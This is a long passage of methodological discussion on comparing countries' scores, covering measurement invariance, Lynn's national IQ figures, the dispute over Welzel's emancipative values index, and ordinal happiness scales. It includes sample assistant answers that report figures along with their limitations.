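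Many researchers now use the comparative fit index (CFI), which is close to 1 when the model fits far better than one in which the items are unrelated. A common rule of thumb accepts the stricter model if the CFI falls by no more than about 0.01. This depends less on sample size, but the CFI pools the misfit across all items and groups, so a fall of 0.005 doesn't show how much of a 4.5-point gap is spurious. Researchers have to work that out separately by calculating or simulating how far a given bias would move the averages.

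Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) write in *Measurement Invariance* that strict forms of invariance, which allow no difference between groups in how a scale measures, rarely hold. Invariance can also fail when the same people are tested twice. One study they describe compared soldiers' symptoms of post-traumatic stress before and after service in Afghanistan or Iraq. The relationship between the soldiers' answers and the underlying condition had changed so much that comparing the scores was virtually impossible, and the researchers recommended treating the two sets of scores as measures of separate constructs.

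Researchers can sometimes still compare groups when a scale fails the test for full invariance. In 1989 Byrne and colleagues introduced partial invariance, in which some loadings or intercepts differ between groups while the rest stay equal and anchor the comparison. If a researcher lets the intercepts of items 3 and 4 in the invented test differ between groups, the model fits perfectly and the estimated difference in the construct is zero, which is correct.

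But she could also free items 1 and 2 and keep 3 and 4 as anchors. The model would fit just as well, but group A would now be 0.6 higher on the construct, and the first two items would be biased in B's favour. The two answers are nine IQ points apart if the construct also has a standard deviation of 1. Choosing between them requires knowledge from outside the data, such as that schools in A drill their pupils in shape puzzles. A technique called alignment assumes that most items are unbiased, which helps when three items agree and one stands out, but not when they split two and two.

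A bias that affects every item equally is even harder to detect. If all four intercepts were 0.6 lower in group B, a model with equal intercepts would fit perfectly and estimate that B is 0.6 lower on the construct. The intercepts could all be lower because nobody in B had ever taken a timed test, or because people there saw no reason to try hard. So passing the test is good evidence only against bias that varies between items.

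A milder approach, approximate invariance, allows many small differences between groups, which the model pulls towards zero but doesn't force to be exactly zero. Van De Schoot and colleagues call this promising and more realistic than demanding exact equality. Some methodologists deny that researchers need invariance to compare averages at all. None of this helps much with Lynn's figures, because all of these methods need people's answers to separate items, and a national average, whether measured or borrowed from a neighbouring country, doesn't include them.

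### What the correlations can support

Defenders of national IQs mostly argue that the figures predict other things well. Lynn and Vanhanen reported a correlation of 0.73 with income per head across the 81 countries with test results, and their supporters cite very high correlations with international school tests. This argument is stronger than critics sometimes admit. Random numbers would be very unlikely to correlate so strongly with income across that many countries, so the figures must contain information about something associated with wealth. The countries with estimated scores did not create the correlation, since adding them lowers it to 0.62.

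The correlation of 0.73 doesn't support the figures themselves, though. If every country's distance from 100 were halved, Pakistan's 80 would become 90, Kenya's 75.2 would become 87.6 and Sierra Leone's 45.07 would become about 72.5. Every correlation with income, school results or anything else would stay the same, because stretching or shrinking a scale doesn't change a correlation. The 0.73 is therefore no better evidence for Sierra Leone's 45.07 than for 72.5.

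Correlations don't establish equal intercepts either. Suppose five countries have the same average reasoning ability, but their people have spent an average of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years at school. Each year of school makes people more familiar with this kind of test and adds two points to their scores at any given level of ability. If the last country averages 100, the others average 84, 88, 92 and 96. This bias alone will make the scores correlate closely with school examination results, and with income too if the better-schooled countries are richer.

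The lower scores could also reflect a real difference in reasoning, since schooling may well make people better at it, at least to some extent. Both explanations predict the same correlation, so the correlation can't show which is right. Answers to individual items might, for example if the gap were large on shape puzzles but absent on other problems that require just as much reasoning.

Correlations within each country can't show whether one country's scores are all too low by the same amount. In the factor model, the covariance between two items depends on their loadings and on how much the construct varies, not on the intercepts. Adding ten points to the score of everyone in Kenya wouldn't change any correlation among Kenyans. A test can therefore predict school marks equally well in two countries even if one country's scores are ten points too low.

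High reliability has the same limitation. In classical test theory, a person's true score is roughly the average she would get over endless repetitions of the test. Leitgöb and colleagues, citing the psychometrician Borsboom, warn against equating this score with her level of what the test is meant to measure. If a puzzle format puts her at a disadvantage every time, that disadvantage lowers her true score.

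This can mislead researchers. The retracted paper on infectious disease treated the strong relationship between infection and national IQ as evidence that disease holds back intelligence. Childhood disease may do so, but poor countries also tend to have more disease. If they also had worse samples and less familiar tests, infection and national IQ would be strongly related even if disease had no effect on intelligence.

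### What an assistant can tell from a published source

An assistant that finds a national IQ online usually has a table of averages and sometimes the study behind one of them. That is enough to check for sampling faults. It can look for the number of people tested, their ages, where they lived, how the researchers chose them, and which test they took in which language. It can also check whether the norms came from the same country and decade, whether the figure is based on any test results, and whether a journal has retracted the paper.

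Measurement is harder to check. If a study tested for invariance, the assistant can report which level held and between which groups. But a 2014 review cited by Leitgöb and colleagues suggests that only a very small share of comparative studies in the social sciences test for invariance before comparing groups. If a study gives each group's average on every item, the assistant can look for uneven gaps like those in the invented test, which would be a warning sign but not proof. If the study gives only a single average per country, the assistant can't establish anything about the intercepts. It should then say that nobody has shown the scores to be comparable, which is a weaker claim than saying that they are not.

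Whether the quantity is well defined depends on which one the user means. The average score of Kenyan adults on a named test, against stated norms, is well defined, but it is unknown without a proper sample. The average intelligence of Kenyans compared with that of Canadians is harder to define. Asher notes that scientists haven't agreed on a definition of intelligence and that IQ tests leave out creativity, empathy and common sense. Researchers could still compare something narrower, such as the ability to solve unfamiliar reasoning problems, but they would need a test that measured it in the same way in both countries.

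The query "Sierra Leone IQ" mentions neither a test nor a purpose. An assistant could reply:

> There is no reliable figure for the average IQ of people in Sierra Leone. The figure of 45.07 that you may see online is implausibly low and comes from a dataset by Richard Lynn that researchers have heavily criticised for its unrepresentative samples. Even with better samples, a gap between countries could reflect schooling or familiarity with the test, and you couldn't tell which from a national average. To compare what pupils have learned, you could use international school assessments such as PISA and TIMSS, which have representative samples, though they don't cover every country and measure achievement rather than intelligence.

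This answer gives the user the number and the reason not to rely on it. Leaving the number out would be defensible, but anyone who had already seen 45.07 elsewhere would learn less. Riot IQ recommends PISA and TIMSS as sounder evidence, and reports that PISA covered 81 countries and economies in 2022 and TIMSS covered 64 countries in 2023. Their samples don't guarantee that every question works the same way in every language, so a small gap between two countries still calls for some caution.

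Questions about large gaps in school results need much less qualification. If a user asks whether pupils in Japan or Brazil scored higher in mathematics in PISA 2022, the assistant should say Japan. The question is about scores on a named test that pupils in both countries took, so it is well defined and doesn't call for a discussion of intercepts. The assistant should also be willing to explain what a score of 115 means to someone who has just taken a professional test with norms from her own country.

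## The dispute over the World Values Survey: whether a failed test rules out comparison

National IQ figures rest on such poor samples that an assistant can reject them without deciding how much invariance matters. The World Values Survey is a harder case. Its researchers have asked people in up to 100 countries the same questions about family, politics and morality, and publish the answers to every item, so anyone can test whether a scale works the same way everywhere. One of the survey's best-known measures fails this test, and political scientists have argued for a decade about whether that makes it useless for comparing countries.

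The political scientist Christian Welzel designed the index of emancipative values to measure how far people favour free choice and equal opportunities. It combines twelve answers in four groups of three. "Autonomy" covers whether people want children to learn independence and imagination rather than obedience. "Equality" covers whether men should come before women in jobs, politics and education. "Choice" covers how acceptable people find divorce, abortion and homosexuality. "Voice" covers the priority they give to free speech and to having a say in national and local affairs.

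José Alemán and Dwayne Woods published a critical test of the index in 2016. Their software could not find a solution for all 98 countries at once, and they reported results for four groups of countries. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense*, describes the same problem with his own models and attributes it to too much non-invariance.

Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, extended the test to all ten of Welzel's "cultural zones". In the survey's sixth wave, from 2010 to 2014, the index failed even configural invariance, the weakest level. Sokolov had to drop the free-speech item in five zones to get any result, and in sub-Saharan Africa that item's loading was negative. The ranking format probably explains part of this, because putting one priority first pushes the others down. But the equality items, which use agree-or-disagree scales, failed too.

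Only the choice items passed, and only under the approximate approach, which tolerates small differences between groups. Even then, Sokolov found that some countries were exceptions. In the wave of 1999 to 2004, the homosexuality item had an average loading of 0.63, but its loading in Pakistan was 0.01, so Pakistanis' views on homosexuality were almost unrelated to the attitude behind their views on divorce and abortion. Sokolov attributed this to Islamic law, which treats homosexual acts as a crime but allows divorce and abortion in some circumstances. He regarded it as a real cultural difference rather than a fault in the survey, and still thought adjusted scores for these countries could be compared with those of others.

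### Whether the index has a hidden cause

These invariance tests assume that a construct causes the answers. A measure that works this way is called reflective, because the answers reflect the construct as a fever and a cough reflect an infection. Symptoms with one cause should tend to occur together, so a symptom that doesn't fit the pattern is suspect.

A formative measure is built up from its parts. Household wealth is a simple example, since it is the sum of a house, savings, a car and so on. Some families own a valuable house and have no savings, but a weak correlation between houses and savings doesn't make total wealth meaningless. In general, a formative score is

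C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_k x_k,

where each x is an item and each w is the weight that the researcher gives it. Nothing in this formula requires the items to correlate, in one country or in all of them.

Welzel and his colleague Ronald Inglehart replied to Alemán and Woods in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016). They argued that many of the survey's value measures are formative, so a test that looks for a common cause is the wrong test. Welzel has continued to defend this position, and Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022). Their first objection is that Welzel's team never gives enough theoretical reason to treat values as formative, and ignores how much harder formative measures are to validate.

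This objection seems right for at least part of the index. Answers on divorce, abortion and homosexuality correlate in most of the world, and a shared outlook on personal freedom is the obvious explanation. Sokolov also favours the reflective reading. The formative reading fits other measures better, as Sokolov (2021) shows in *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*. Some people believe democracy means rule by religious authorities, and others believe it means the army taking charge. Someone can hold either belief without the other, so a count of such misconceptions can be useful even if they barely correlate.

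Calling a measure formative doesn't remove the problem of comparability, either. If a translator makes one question sound harsher in Turkish than in Spanish, the Turkish total will be too low whether or not the items have a common cause. Sokolov (2021) notes in *Comparability of Formative Measures* that a simple average also assumes that every item deserves the same weight and that answers contain no error.

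Combining measures of different things can hide the effect of each. Sokolov simulated three related attitudes, two of which raised an outcome (with effects of 0.7 and 0.3) while the third lowered it (−0.3). A researcher who averaged all nine items would find a positive association of about 0.45 with the outcome and might well conclude that all three attitudes raised it.

### Answers near the end of a scale

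*Non-invariance* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2021) offers a second defence, which would apply even to a reflective measure. Survey items have a lowest and a highest answer. When a country's average lies close to one end, answers have little room to vary, and the correlations between items change for purely arithmetical reasons. A failed test therefore doesn't show that people in different countries understood the questions differently.

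Suppose that people in two countries answer yes-or-no questions about whether divorce and homosexuality are acceptable. In country A, half the people accept both and the other half accept neither, so the two answers correlate perfectly. In country B, half accept divorce but only 5 per cent accept homosexuality, and everyone who accepts homosexuality also accepts divorce. The answers in B are as consistent as those totals allow, yet their correlation is only 0.23. A researcher who looked only at the correlations might think that the questions meant something different in B.

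Meuleman and colleagues reply that researchers already have factor models for answers in ordered categories. In these models, a continuous attitude lies behind each answer, and people say yes once their attitude passes some threshold. In country B, the threshold for accepting divorce would be in the middle of the attitude's range, and the threshold for accepting homosexuality would be near the permissive end. In the model, one attitude would then explain both answers, as in country A. But the method usually requires assuming that the attitude follows a bell curve, and it becomes imprecise when very few people choose one of the answers.

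Sokolov tested the full index with an estimator designed for such data, treating nine of the twelve items as ordered categories, and the index still failed. Closed scales are therefore unlikely to explain the whole failure, but they might explain some of it, including Pakistan's loading of 0.01. That loading comes from a model that treats the choice items as continuous, even though answers to them cluster at the bottom of the scale in most countries.

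In their rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) stand by their argument and support it with a mathematical proof and an example from the survey. They hold that differences between countries' averages on closed scales produce non-invariance by themselves, so the usual tests cannot establish that a measure is inequivalent. Such a proof is a good reason not to treat a failed test as decisive, but it doesn't show that people in different countries understood the questions in the same way.

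### Whether links to other variables can settle the matter

Welzel prefers to judge a measure by how well it predicts what theory says it should. This idea goes back to Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), a reply to Rudnev, he complains that scholars throw out constructs with strong and meaningful links to other things merely because the items don't cohere. Welzel and colleagues report that non-invariance does not affect the index's links with other variables.

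Welzel and Inglehart also think coherence among individuals is the wrong thing to look for in a measure of national culture. Sokolov reports that they found choice and voice correlate at only 0.22 among individuals but at 0.62 among country averages. One explanation is that much of the variation in individual answers, perhaps half, is random noise, which cancels out when a researcher averages over a thousand people.

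Meuleman and colleagues' most important objection is that this kind of validation already assumes comparability. To test whether emancipative values go with democracy, a researcher has to compare countries' scores. If something about the survey, such as people's fear of giving an unpopular answer, lowers scores in undemocratic countries, that bias will itself create a link with democracy, which the researcher would then take as evidence that the scores are sound. Meuleman and colleagues give two examples in which violations of invariance substantially distort the conclusions.

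Sokolov's simulations show how this can happen. He generated two attitudes that correlated at 0.25, divided 100,000 simulated people at random into 100 countries, and added a small bias to each country's average on both attitudes. Because the two biases tended to go up and down together, the correlation between country averages rose to 0.55, an increase due entirely to bias. Welzel and Inglehart reported a similar jump, from 0.22 to 0.62.

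The simulation shows that bias can produce such a jump, but it probably exaggerates how easily. Sokolov assigned people to countries at random, so the true averages differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The biases had a standard deviation of 0.04, which made them larger than the true differences. Actual countries differ by much more than chance, and biases of that size would hardly affect their correlations. But biases in real surveys can also be much larger, so the simulation doesn't show whether they would outweigh the true differences between countries.

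Fischer, Poortinga and colleagues make a similar case in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, using two simulations, earlier research on intelligence and response styles, and the survey's choice items. They agree with Welzel that factor analysis can mislead when the data violate its assumptions, but they argue that a result can fit the theory's predictions and still contain systematic bias.

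One reanalysis gives an idea of how much the bias affects results. Inglehart, Welzel and a colleague had found that fewer people are willing to fight for their country where the public is more accepting of divorce, abortion and homosexuality. Sokolov repeated the analysis for 58 countries with adjusted scores. The raw averages had overstated the association by about 13 per cent, but its direction stayed the same.

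Links with external variables can still be good evidence if researchers check them against likely sources of error. Sokolov (2021) compared how strongly misconceptions about democracy were linked to real influences and to signs of careless answering, such as how often people in a country contradicted themselves or agreed with everything. Belief in religious rule was most common in religious countries, and belief in army rule was most common in countries with severe repression. Both patterns were stronger than the links with careless answering, though a tendency to agree raised the religious score somewhat. He concluded that the measure was useful for comparing countries even though it had failed the test for configural invariance.

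He also explains that bias is more worrying when it is related to the true scores or to their causes or effects, because it can then strengthen an association or distort it in less predictable ways. Bias unrelated to any of these adds noise and tends to weaken associations, so a strong association found despite it is probably real.

### Choosing what to compare

Some psychometricians reject the requirement of invariance. They point out that scalar invariance means only that the gap between two groups, adjusted for the loadings, is the same on every item. When the gaps differ, researchers can still average them. Medical researchers do this when they report the average effect of a drug that helps some patients more than others, and they treat that average as meaningful.

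In the invented four-item test from the discussion of IQ, two items showed no gap between the groups and two showed a gap of 0.6, so the result was zero, 0.3 or 0.6 depending on which items the researcher trusted. Researchers usually assume that one of these figures is the true difference and try to find it. On the more permissive view, no true difference exists independently of the items, because each choice of items defines the comparison differently, and the researcher should defend that definition with knowledge of the subject.

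In a study of many countries, a method that drops items when they work differently in the two countries being compared may compare Poland with Germany on one set of questions and Poland with Austria on another. Keeping every item avoids this, and the disagreement among the items can then count as an extra source of uncertainty. If the four items are a random sample of those the researcher might have used, the choice of items alone gives the gap of 0.3 a standard error of about 0.17, however many people took the test.

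The argument is persuasive when the questions themselves define what the user wants to know, but less so when the user cares about something beyond them. If a woman wants to know whether she reasons better than her colleague, and he had practised half the test puzzles at school, she won't be satisfied to learn that the answer depends on a definition. Even people who hold the permissive view want evidence that the translations are equivalent.

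Other psychometricians reply that invariance is not sufficient for a valid comparison, either. A model can have the same loadings and intercepts in two countries even though the factor behind the answers differs. Three questions about churchgoing might measure faith in one country and obedience to custom in another, yet produce identical statistics in both. To find out, researchers have to study how people in each country understand the questions, which may take linguists or anthropologists.

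*The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) traces the demand for invariance to worries about fairness when tests decide individuals' futures. An employer choosing between two applicants needs a test on which equally able people can expect equal scores. According to the article, the assumptions behind this demand are usually irrelevant to comparisons between societies. Its example is the General System Justification Scale, which measures how fair and legitimate people find their society. The article argues that this scale's links to other variables can establish meaningful differences between groups even if it fails the invariance criteria.

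The article also favors scores that are openly non-invariant over scores that researchers have adjusted to reach partial or approximate invariance. Suppose, for example, that people in a country with corrupt officials rate their society as fairly just overall but give very low marks on whether policies serve the common good. Those marks are informative about that society, and a method that treats the question as an outlier would throw them out. But if a clumsy translation caused the low marks, they should be discarded. The article therefore says researchers should separate such method bias from differences in the construct itself, and state in advance what they want the scale for.

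The dispute continues. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (2025), published in the same journal as the exchange between Welzel and Meuleman, calls invariance valuable but not strictly necessary for every comparison of countries' average scores.

### How large a bias would have to be

Much of this disagreement makes no difference to a particular ranking if the gap is large enough. Suppose that country A leads country B by D points on an average of k items, and that bias has raised A's answers relative to B's by b points on m of those items. The bias has added mb/k to the gap. It reverses the true order only if mb/k is greater than D, which means that

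b > kD / m.

The choice items run from 1 to 10, and there are three of them.

| A's lead on the average | Bias that would cancel it, if in one item | Bias that would cancel it, if in all three items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 2.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 4.0 | 12.0 (impossible) | 4.0 |

Sokolov estimates that bias in a single item can be as large as a third of its range, which is 3 points here. That much bias in one item would shift the three-item average by 1 point, so it could erase a lead of 1 point, and a much smaller bias could erase a lead of 0.3. A lead of 4 points would survive even if all three items had the maximum bias in the same direction.

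Oberski (2014), in *Evaluating Sensitivity of Parameters of Interest to Measurement Invariance in Latent Variable Models*, turned this idea into a statistic for factor models. Unlike fit statistics, this statistic estimates how much the result would change if the model let a given loading or intercept differ between groups. In Oberski's simulation, two groups differed by 0.2 on a construct with three items. When one item was biased by 0.3 in favour of the higher group, the model estimated the difference at about 0.31, so roughly a third of the bias reached the result. A bias of about 0.6 in the other direction would have hidden the entire difference, as the formula also predicts.

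An assistant with only the published averages can't calculate Oberski's statistic, but it can do the simpler sum. It then has to judge whether a bias of that size is plausible, taking any failed test into account.

For the choice items, Sokolov found that raw and adjusted country averages correlated at between 0.905 and 0.935 in three of the four waves he compared. If both sets of averages follow a bell curve, a correlation of that size means that adjustment reverses the ranking of roughly one pair of countries in eight. In the 1999 to 2004 wave, where the correlation was 0.817, it would reverse about one in five. Most of the reversed pairs will have similar averages.

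### What an assistant should say

An assistant should report a failed invariance test as evidence when it could change the answer, and whether it could depends on what the user wants to do. Someone who asks whether richer countries tend to have more emancipative values needs only the direction of the association, which moderate bias may well not change. A journalist publishing a league table needs much more precision, and an employer comparing applicants from different countries needs a test that is fair to each applicant.

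Suppose a user asks which of two countries has more emancipative values, and the index, which runs from 0 to 1, gives them 0.46 and 0.44. With twelve equally weighted items, bias in a single item could produce that gap if it amounted to about a quarter of the item's range. The assistant might reply:

> The first country scores slightly higher, 0.46 against 0.44, but I wouldn't take that as a real difference in values. The index has failed tests of whether its questions work the same way across countries. Experts disagree about how much those tests matter, but a gap this small could come from answers to a single question. If you're mainly interested in attitudes to divorce, abortion and homosexuality, the survey's questions on those are easier to compare.

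"Experts disagree" is accurate here, and it helps the user because the assistant also explains what they disagree about and why it affects this pair. The same phrase would mislead a user who asked whether Swedes or Pakistanis are more accepting of homosexuality, because the answer is Swedes and the dispute over invariance gives no reason to doubt it.

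## Happiness rankings: ordered answers without a known scale

An AI assistant asked "Which country is happiest?" will probably say Finland, which came first again in the 2026 World Happiness Report. The report's chapter *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) gives Finland an average life rating of 7.764 out of 10, followed by Iceland at 7.540, with Afghanistan last at 1.446. Each score comes from a single question, so there is no dispute about whether different items belong together. But even if everyone understood the question in the same way, their answers would only rank them by happiness, and nobody would know how far apart they are.

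The question asks people to imagine a ladder with steps from 0 to 10 and say which step they are on. Smithsonian Magazine's *Finland Is Named the Happiest Country in the World* explains that the top is "the best possible life for you" and the bottom is the worst. Other surveys ask about happiness directly. The World Values Survey, for example, lets people choose between "very happy", "rather happy", "not very happy" and "not at all happy".

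Each of these answers covers a range of feeling, so two people can both say "very happy" although one is much happier than the other. Someone who moves from step 6 to step 7 thinks her life has improved, but the improvement may be larger or smaller than a move from 2 to 3. A scale that records only order is called ordinal. To calculate an average, researchers have to give each answer a number. They usually choose 1, 2, 3 and so on, which assumes that all the steps are equal, but scores of 1, 4 and 9 would keep everyone in the same order. Bond and Lang (2014), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, compare this to being unable to agree whether to measure height in centimetres, the logarithm of centimetres or their exponential.

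### The same answers, two rankings

Suppose happiness follows a bell curve in two groups. Group A has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. Group B has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so its members are slightly less happy on average but vary more. In both groups, people say "not too happy" if their happiness is below 0, "very happy" if it is above 1, and "pretty happy" if it is in between.

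Now replace each person's happiness, x, with eˣ. This transformation preserves rank, because eˣ rises whenever x does. The boundaries between the answers move from 0 and 1 to 1 and 2.72, so everyone gives the same answer as before. If x follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of eˣ is

e^(μ + σ²/2).

For A that is e^0.7, or about 2.01. For B it is e^1.125, or about 3.08.

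| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Not too happy | 42.1% | 50.0% |
| Pretty happy | 36.7% | 24.8% |
| Very happy | 21.2% | 25.2% |
| Mean on the first scale | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Mean on the second scale | 2.01 | 3.08 |

A has the higher mean on the first scale and B on the second, because the exponential stretches the top of the scale. The distance from 0 to 1 becomes 1.7, while the distance from 3 to 4 becomes 34.5. About 2.3 per cent of B is above 3 on the first scale, compared with 0.3 per cent of A, and these few people greatly raise B's mean on the second.

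Interviewing ten million people instead of a thousand would make the percentages in the table more precise, but it wouldn't help to choose between the scales, because both predict exactly the same percentages. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, mention a proposal to use response times, which might help. People tend to answer faster when their feelings are far from the boundary between two answers, so the time they take gives some idea of where their feelings fall within a category.

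### When the order of two averages is certain

*The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) sets out when a survey of this kind can show which group is happier on average. The same group must have at least as large a share of its members above every level of happiness. Every rank-preserving scale then gives the same order. In the example, neither group meets this condition. The share above a given level is 34 per cent in both groups at 0.6, but it is larger in A at lower levels and larger in B at higher ones.

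Researchers see only the answers, so they need a very lopsided result to be sure that one distribution lies wholly above the other. With three possible answers, A is certain to have the higher mean only if

- nobody in A says "not too happy", since even a few people could be miserable enough to pull A's mean below B's;
- nobody in B says "very happy", for the opposite reason; and
- the share of A that says "very happy" is at least as large as the share of B that says "pretty happy".

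The third condition is needed because everyone in A who says "pretty happy" might be at the bottom of that range, and everyone in B who says so might be at the top.

Assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in both groups makes the means easy to estimate, but their order holds on every scale only if the standard deviations are exactly equal. The assumption can also produce strange results. In one of Bond and Lang's examples, 55 per cent of each group is "not too happy", while 20 per cent of the first group and 15 per cent of the second are "very happy". The first group's answers look better, but if both groups use the same boundaries, set at 0 and 1, the fitted bell curves have means of −0.18 for the first group and −0.14 for the second. The first group's curve must be wider to fit its extra "very happy" answers, and with 55 per cent of the group still below 0, a wider curve has a lower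 mean.

In an empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) examined nine well-known findings, including some on marriage, age, disability and economic growth. None met the conditions for a ranking to be certain. Malaysia came closest among the countries in the World Values Survey, because none of its 1,300 respondents said "not at all happy". But respondents in every other country used all four answers, so Malaysia could not be ranked against any of those countries.

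Bond and Lang then ranked 59 countries on several scales. For the two most extreme, they stretched the differences among either the happiest or the unhappiest people until happiness in the average country was as skewed as American wealth. Nigeria came first on one of these scales and last on the other, and Ghana went from second to 57th. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.19. Some countries moved much less. Uzbekistan was always in the top eight and Iraq always in the bottom ten, so the evidence that Uzbeks were happier than Iraqis is much better than the evidence on whether Nigerians or Swedes were happier.

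### People who use the answers differently

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone uses the same boundaries between answers. A second problem arises if "very happy" takes more happiness in one country than in another. This can create a false gap between the countries, much as unequal intercepts can between two groups' test scores. Either problem can occur without the other, since people everywhere might use the same unequal steps, or people in each country might use equal steps but start from different levels of happiness.

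Bond and Lang call the assumption of common boundaries "heroic" for a survey in many languages. They estimated how much happiness it took for people in each country to say "very happy", and found that this boundary tended to be low in the countries with the highest average happiness. Mexico, Colombia and Nigeria, all in the top five if happiness follows a bell curve, were among the ten countries with the lowest boundaries. Qatar was an exception, ranking eighth in happiness with the second-highest boundary. These estimates also assume a bell curve, so they give reason for suspicion but don't measure how people in each country use the words.

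In 2004 the political scientist Gary King and his colleagues proposed a more direct check called anchoring vignettes. Researchers ask people to rate themselves and a few fictional characters, and everyone reads the same descriptions of the characters. Suppose Anna puts herself on step 7 of the ladder and Ben puts himself on step 6. Both then read about Maria, who has a poorly paid job and a bad back, and Carlos, who has good health and a close family.

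| | Maria | Carlos | Self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's ratings | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Ben's ratings | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Anna thinks her life is better than Maria's but worse than Carlos's. Ben thinks his life is better than both Maria's and Carlos's. So Ben seems more satisfied than Anna, although he gave himself the lower number.

This conclusion needs two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people judge the characters by the same standard they apply to themselves. It fails if Ben is strict about strangers and generous to himself. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone takes a character's situation to represent the same level of satisfaction. It fails if readers in one country see a woman who lives alone as independent and readers in another see her as unfortunate. People's own happiness may also affect how happy they imagine a character to be.

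Vignettes can change the results a great deal. In King's best-known example, people in China reported having more say in their government than people in Mexico did, although only Mexico had competitive national elections. Adjusting the answers using vignettes reversed that order. Angelini and colleagues (2014) applied the method to life satisfaction among people over 50 in ten European countries and concluded that differences in how people used the scale explained much of the gap between countries.

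But the assumptions have not always held. Bago d'Uva and colleagues (2011) tested them on older people in England and rejected both for questions about physical functioning. The results for mental functioning were less clear. A ranking adjusted with vignettes is therefore a useful comparison, but it isn't necessarily more accurate than the original. Vignettes also don't solve the first problem, since they show that Anna is below Carlos and Ben is above him, but not by how much.

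### How unequal the steps would have to be

Bond and Lang showed that rankings can be reversed. Their critics reply that many reversals require people to use the answers in ways that nobody does. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, start with the scores that researchers give to the answers. In the example above, A has 7.9 percentage points more people who are at least "pretty happy", but 4.1 points fewer who are "very happy". If the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" has size d₁ and the step to "very happy" has size d₂, A's lead is

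0.079 d₁ − 0.041 d₂.

If the steps between answers are equal, A ranks higher. B moves ahead once the upper step is about twice the lower one, which is plausible when people have only three answers to choose from.

If one group does better at every boundary between answers, no choice of scores can reverse the order. Bond and Lang give figures for Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that gave poor families vouchers to move to better-off areas. Among the people who moved, 26.2 per cent were "very happy" and 17.4 per cent "not too happy", against 24.2 and 28.8 per cent in a comparable group without vouchers. The movers therefore rank higher whatever scores the three answers get.

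Bond and Lang could still reverse this result by assuming a different distribution of happiness within each answer. They suggest that most people gained from moving, while a few who had been extremely happy in their old neighbourhoods lost friends they could not replace. That is possible, but Kaiser and Vendrik call such reversals highly speculative when the answers provide no evidence for them. Their objection seems right about plausibility, but it doesn't refute Bond and Lang, who claimed only that the answers cannot rule out a reversal.

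Longer scales make extreme transformations harder to believe. If an exponential scale like the example's applied to answers from 0 to 10, the step from 9 to 10 would be over 8,000 times as large as the step from 0 to 1. Kaiser and Vendrik reanalysed a large German survey with eleven possible answers and found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the variables they studied.

Some evidence suggests that people treat the steps on such scales as roughly even. *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales* (Plant, 2024) describes a study in which people rated their height between "very short" and "very tall". Their ratings rose almost in a straight line with their measured height. In another study, people placed labels such as "bad", "not bad" and "very good" on a scale from 1 to 1,000 and spaced them roughly evenly. Plant argues that even steps are also the sensible choice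 for anyone who wants to be understood, because a listener would expect them.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, studied 1,268 people in the UK to test whether people treat the steps of a rating scale as equal. They asked some participants to treat the steps of a life satisfaction scale as equal, and compared their answers with those of participants who got no such instruction. They also compared participants' ratings of their own height and weight with the actual figures, and let participants show with sliders how far apart they thought the steps were. In the slider task, 42 per cent said their steps were equal.

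Kaiser and Lepinteur summarised the results with an index, the standard deviation of the step sizes divided by its largest possible value. The index is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole scale. The four methods gave values between 0.105 and 0.151, which they regard as mild. On a scale from 0 to 10, a value of 0.15 means that steps typically differ from their average size by about 45 per cent. That is noticeable, but the exponential scale with its 8,000-fold difference would score about 0.63. The methods disagreed about which steps were larger, so researchers can't simply correct for the unevenness.

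Kaiser and Lepinteur reanalysed 73 economics papers on wellbeing in the newer version of their paper. About 25 per cent of the results changed direction under some plausible spacing of the steps on the answer scale, and about 60 per cent did if any spacing that kept the steps in order was allowed. Precisely estimated results were much less likely to change direction. The relative sizes of effects were more sensitive to the spacing than their directions were. For example, Bond and Lang found that a one-point rise in unemployment lowered life satisfaction as much as a 1.7-point rise in inflation on the usual assumptions, but that modest changes to the scale could make the figure 1.0 or 2.1. An assistant can therefore be more confident that unemployment makes people less satisfied than about how much inflation would do equal harm.

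This evidence answers only part of the challenge. A study of people in Britain can't show whether Nigerians and Swedes use the steps alike. Researchers can check people's ratings of their height with a ruler, but they have to assume that people rate their happiness in a similar way. Plant takes it as obvious that happiness comes in amounts. His view fits how people talk, since most would say that losing a child is enormously worse than losing a wallet, not just worse. If he is right, average happiness is a definite quantity, and better evidence about how people answer could help researchers estimate it. If happiness has only an order, no step sizes are correct, and a country has no average happiness.

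Lang told Medical Xpress (2019) that governments should look instead at suicide, longevity, illness and environmental damage. Those have known units, but they don't measure how satisfied people are. Bond and Lang also admit that a happiness scale tied to one such outcome might rank groups differently from a scale tied to another.

### What the World Happiness Report ranks

Helliwell and colleagues say openly that they rank countries by how people evaluate their lives, not by how happy they feel. They defend the word "happiness" partly because philosophers have long used it for a good life, and say that people give quite different answers when asked about their feelings. The choice of measure affects the ranking. All five Nordic countries are in the top six for life evaluation, but the top ten for positive emotions (laughter, enjoyment, and learning or doing something interesting) includes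 six Latin American countries and only one from Western Europe. "Which country is happiest?" is therefore underspecified, even leaving aside the size of the steps on the scale.

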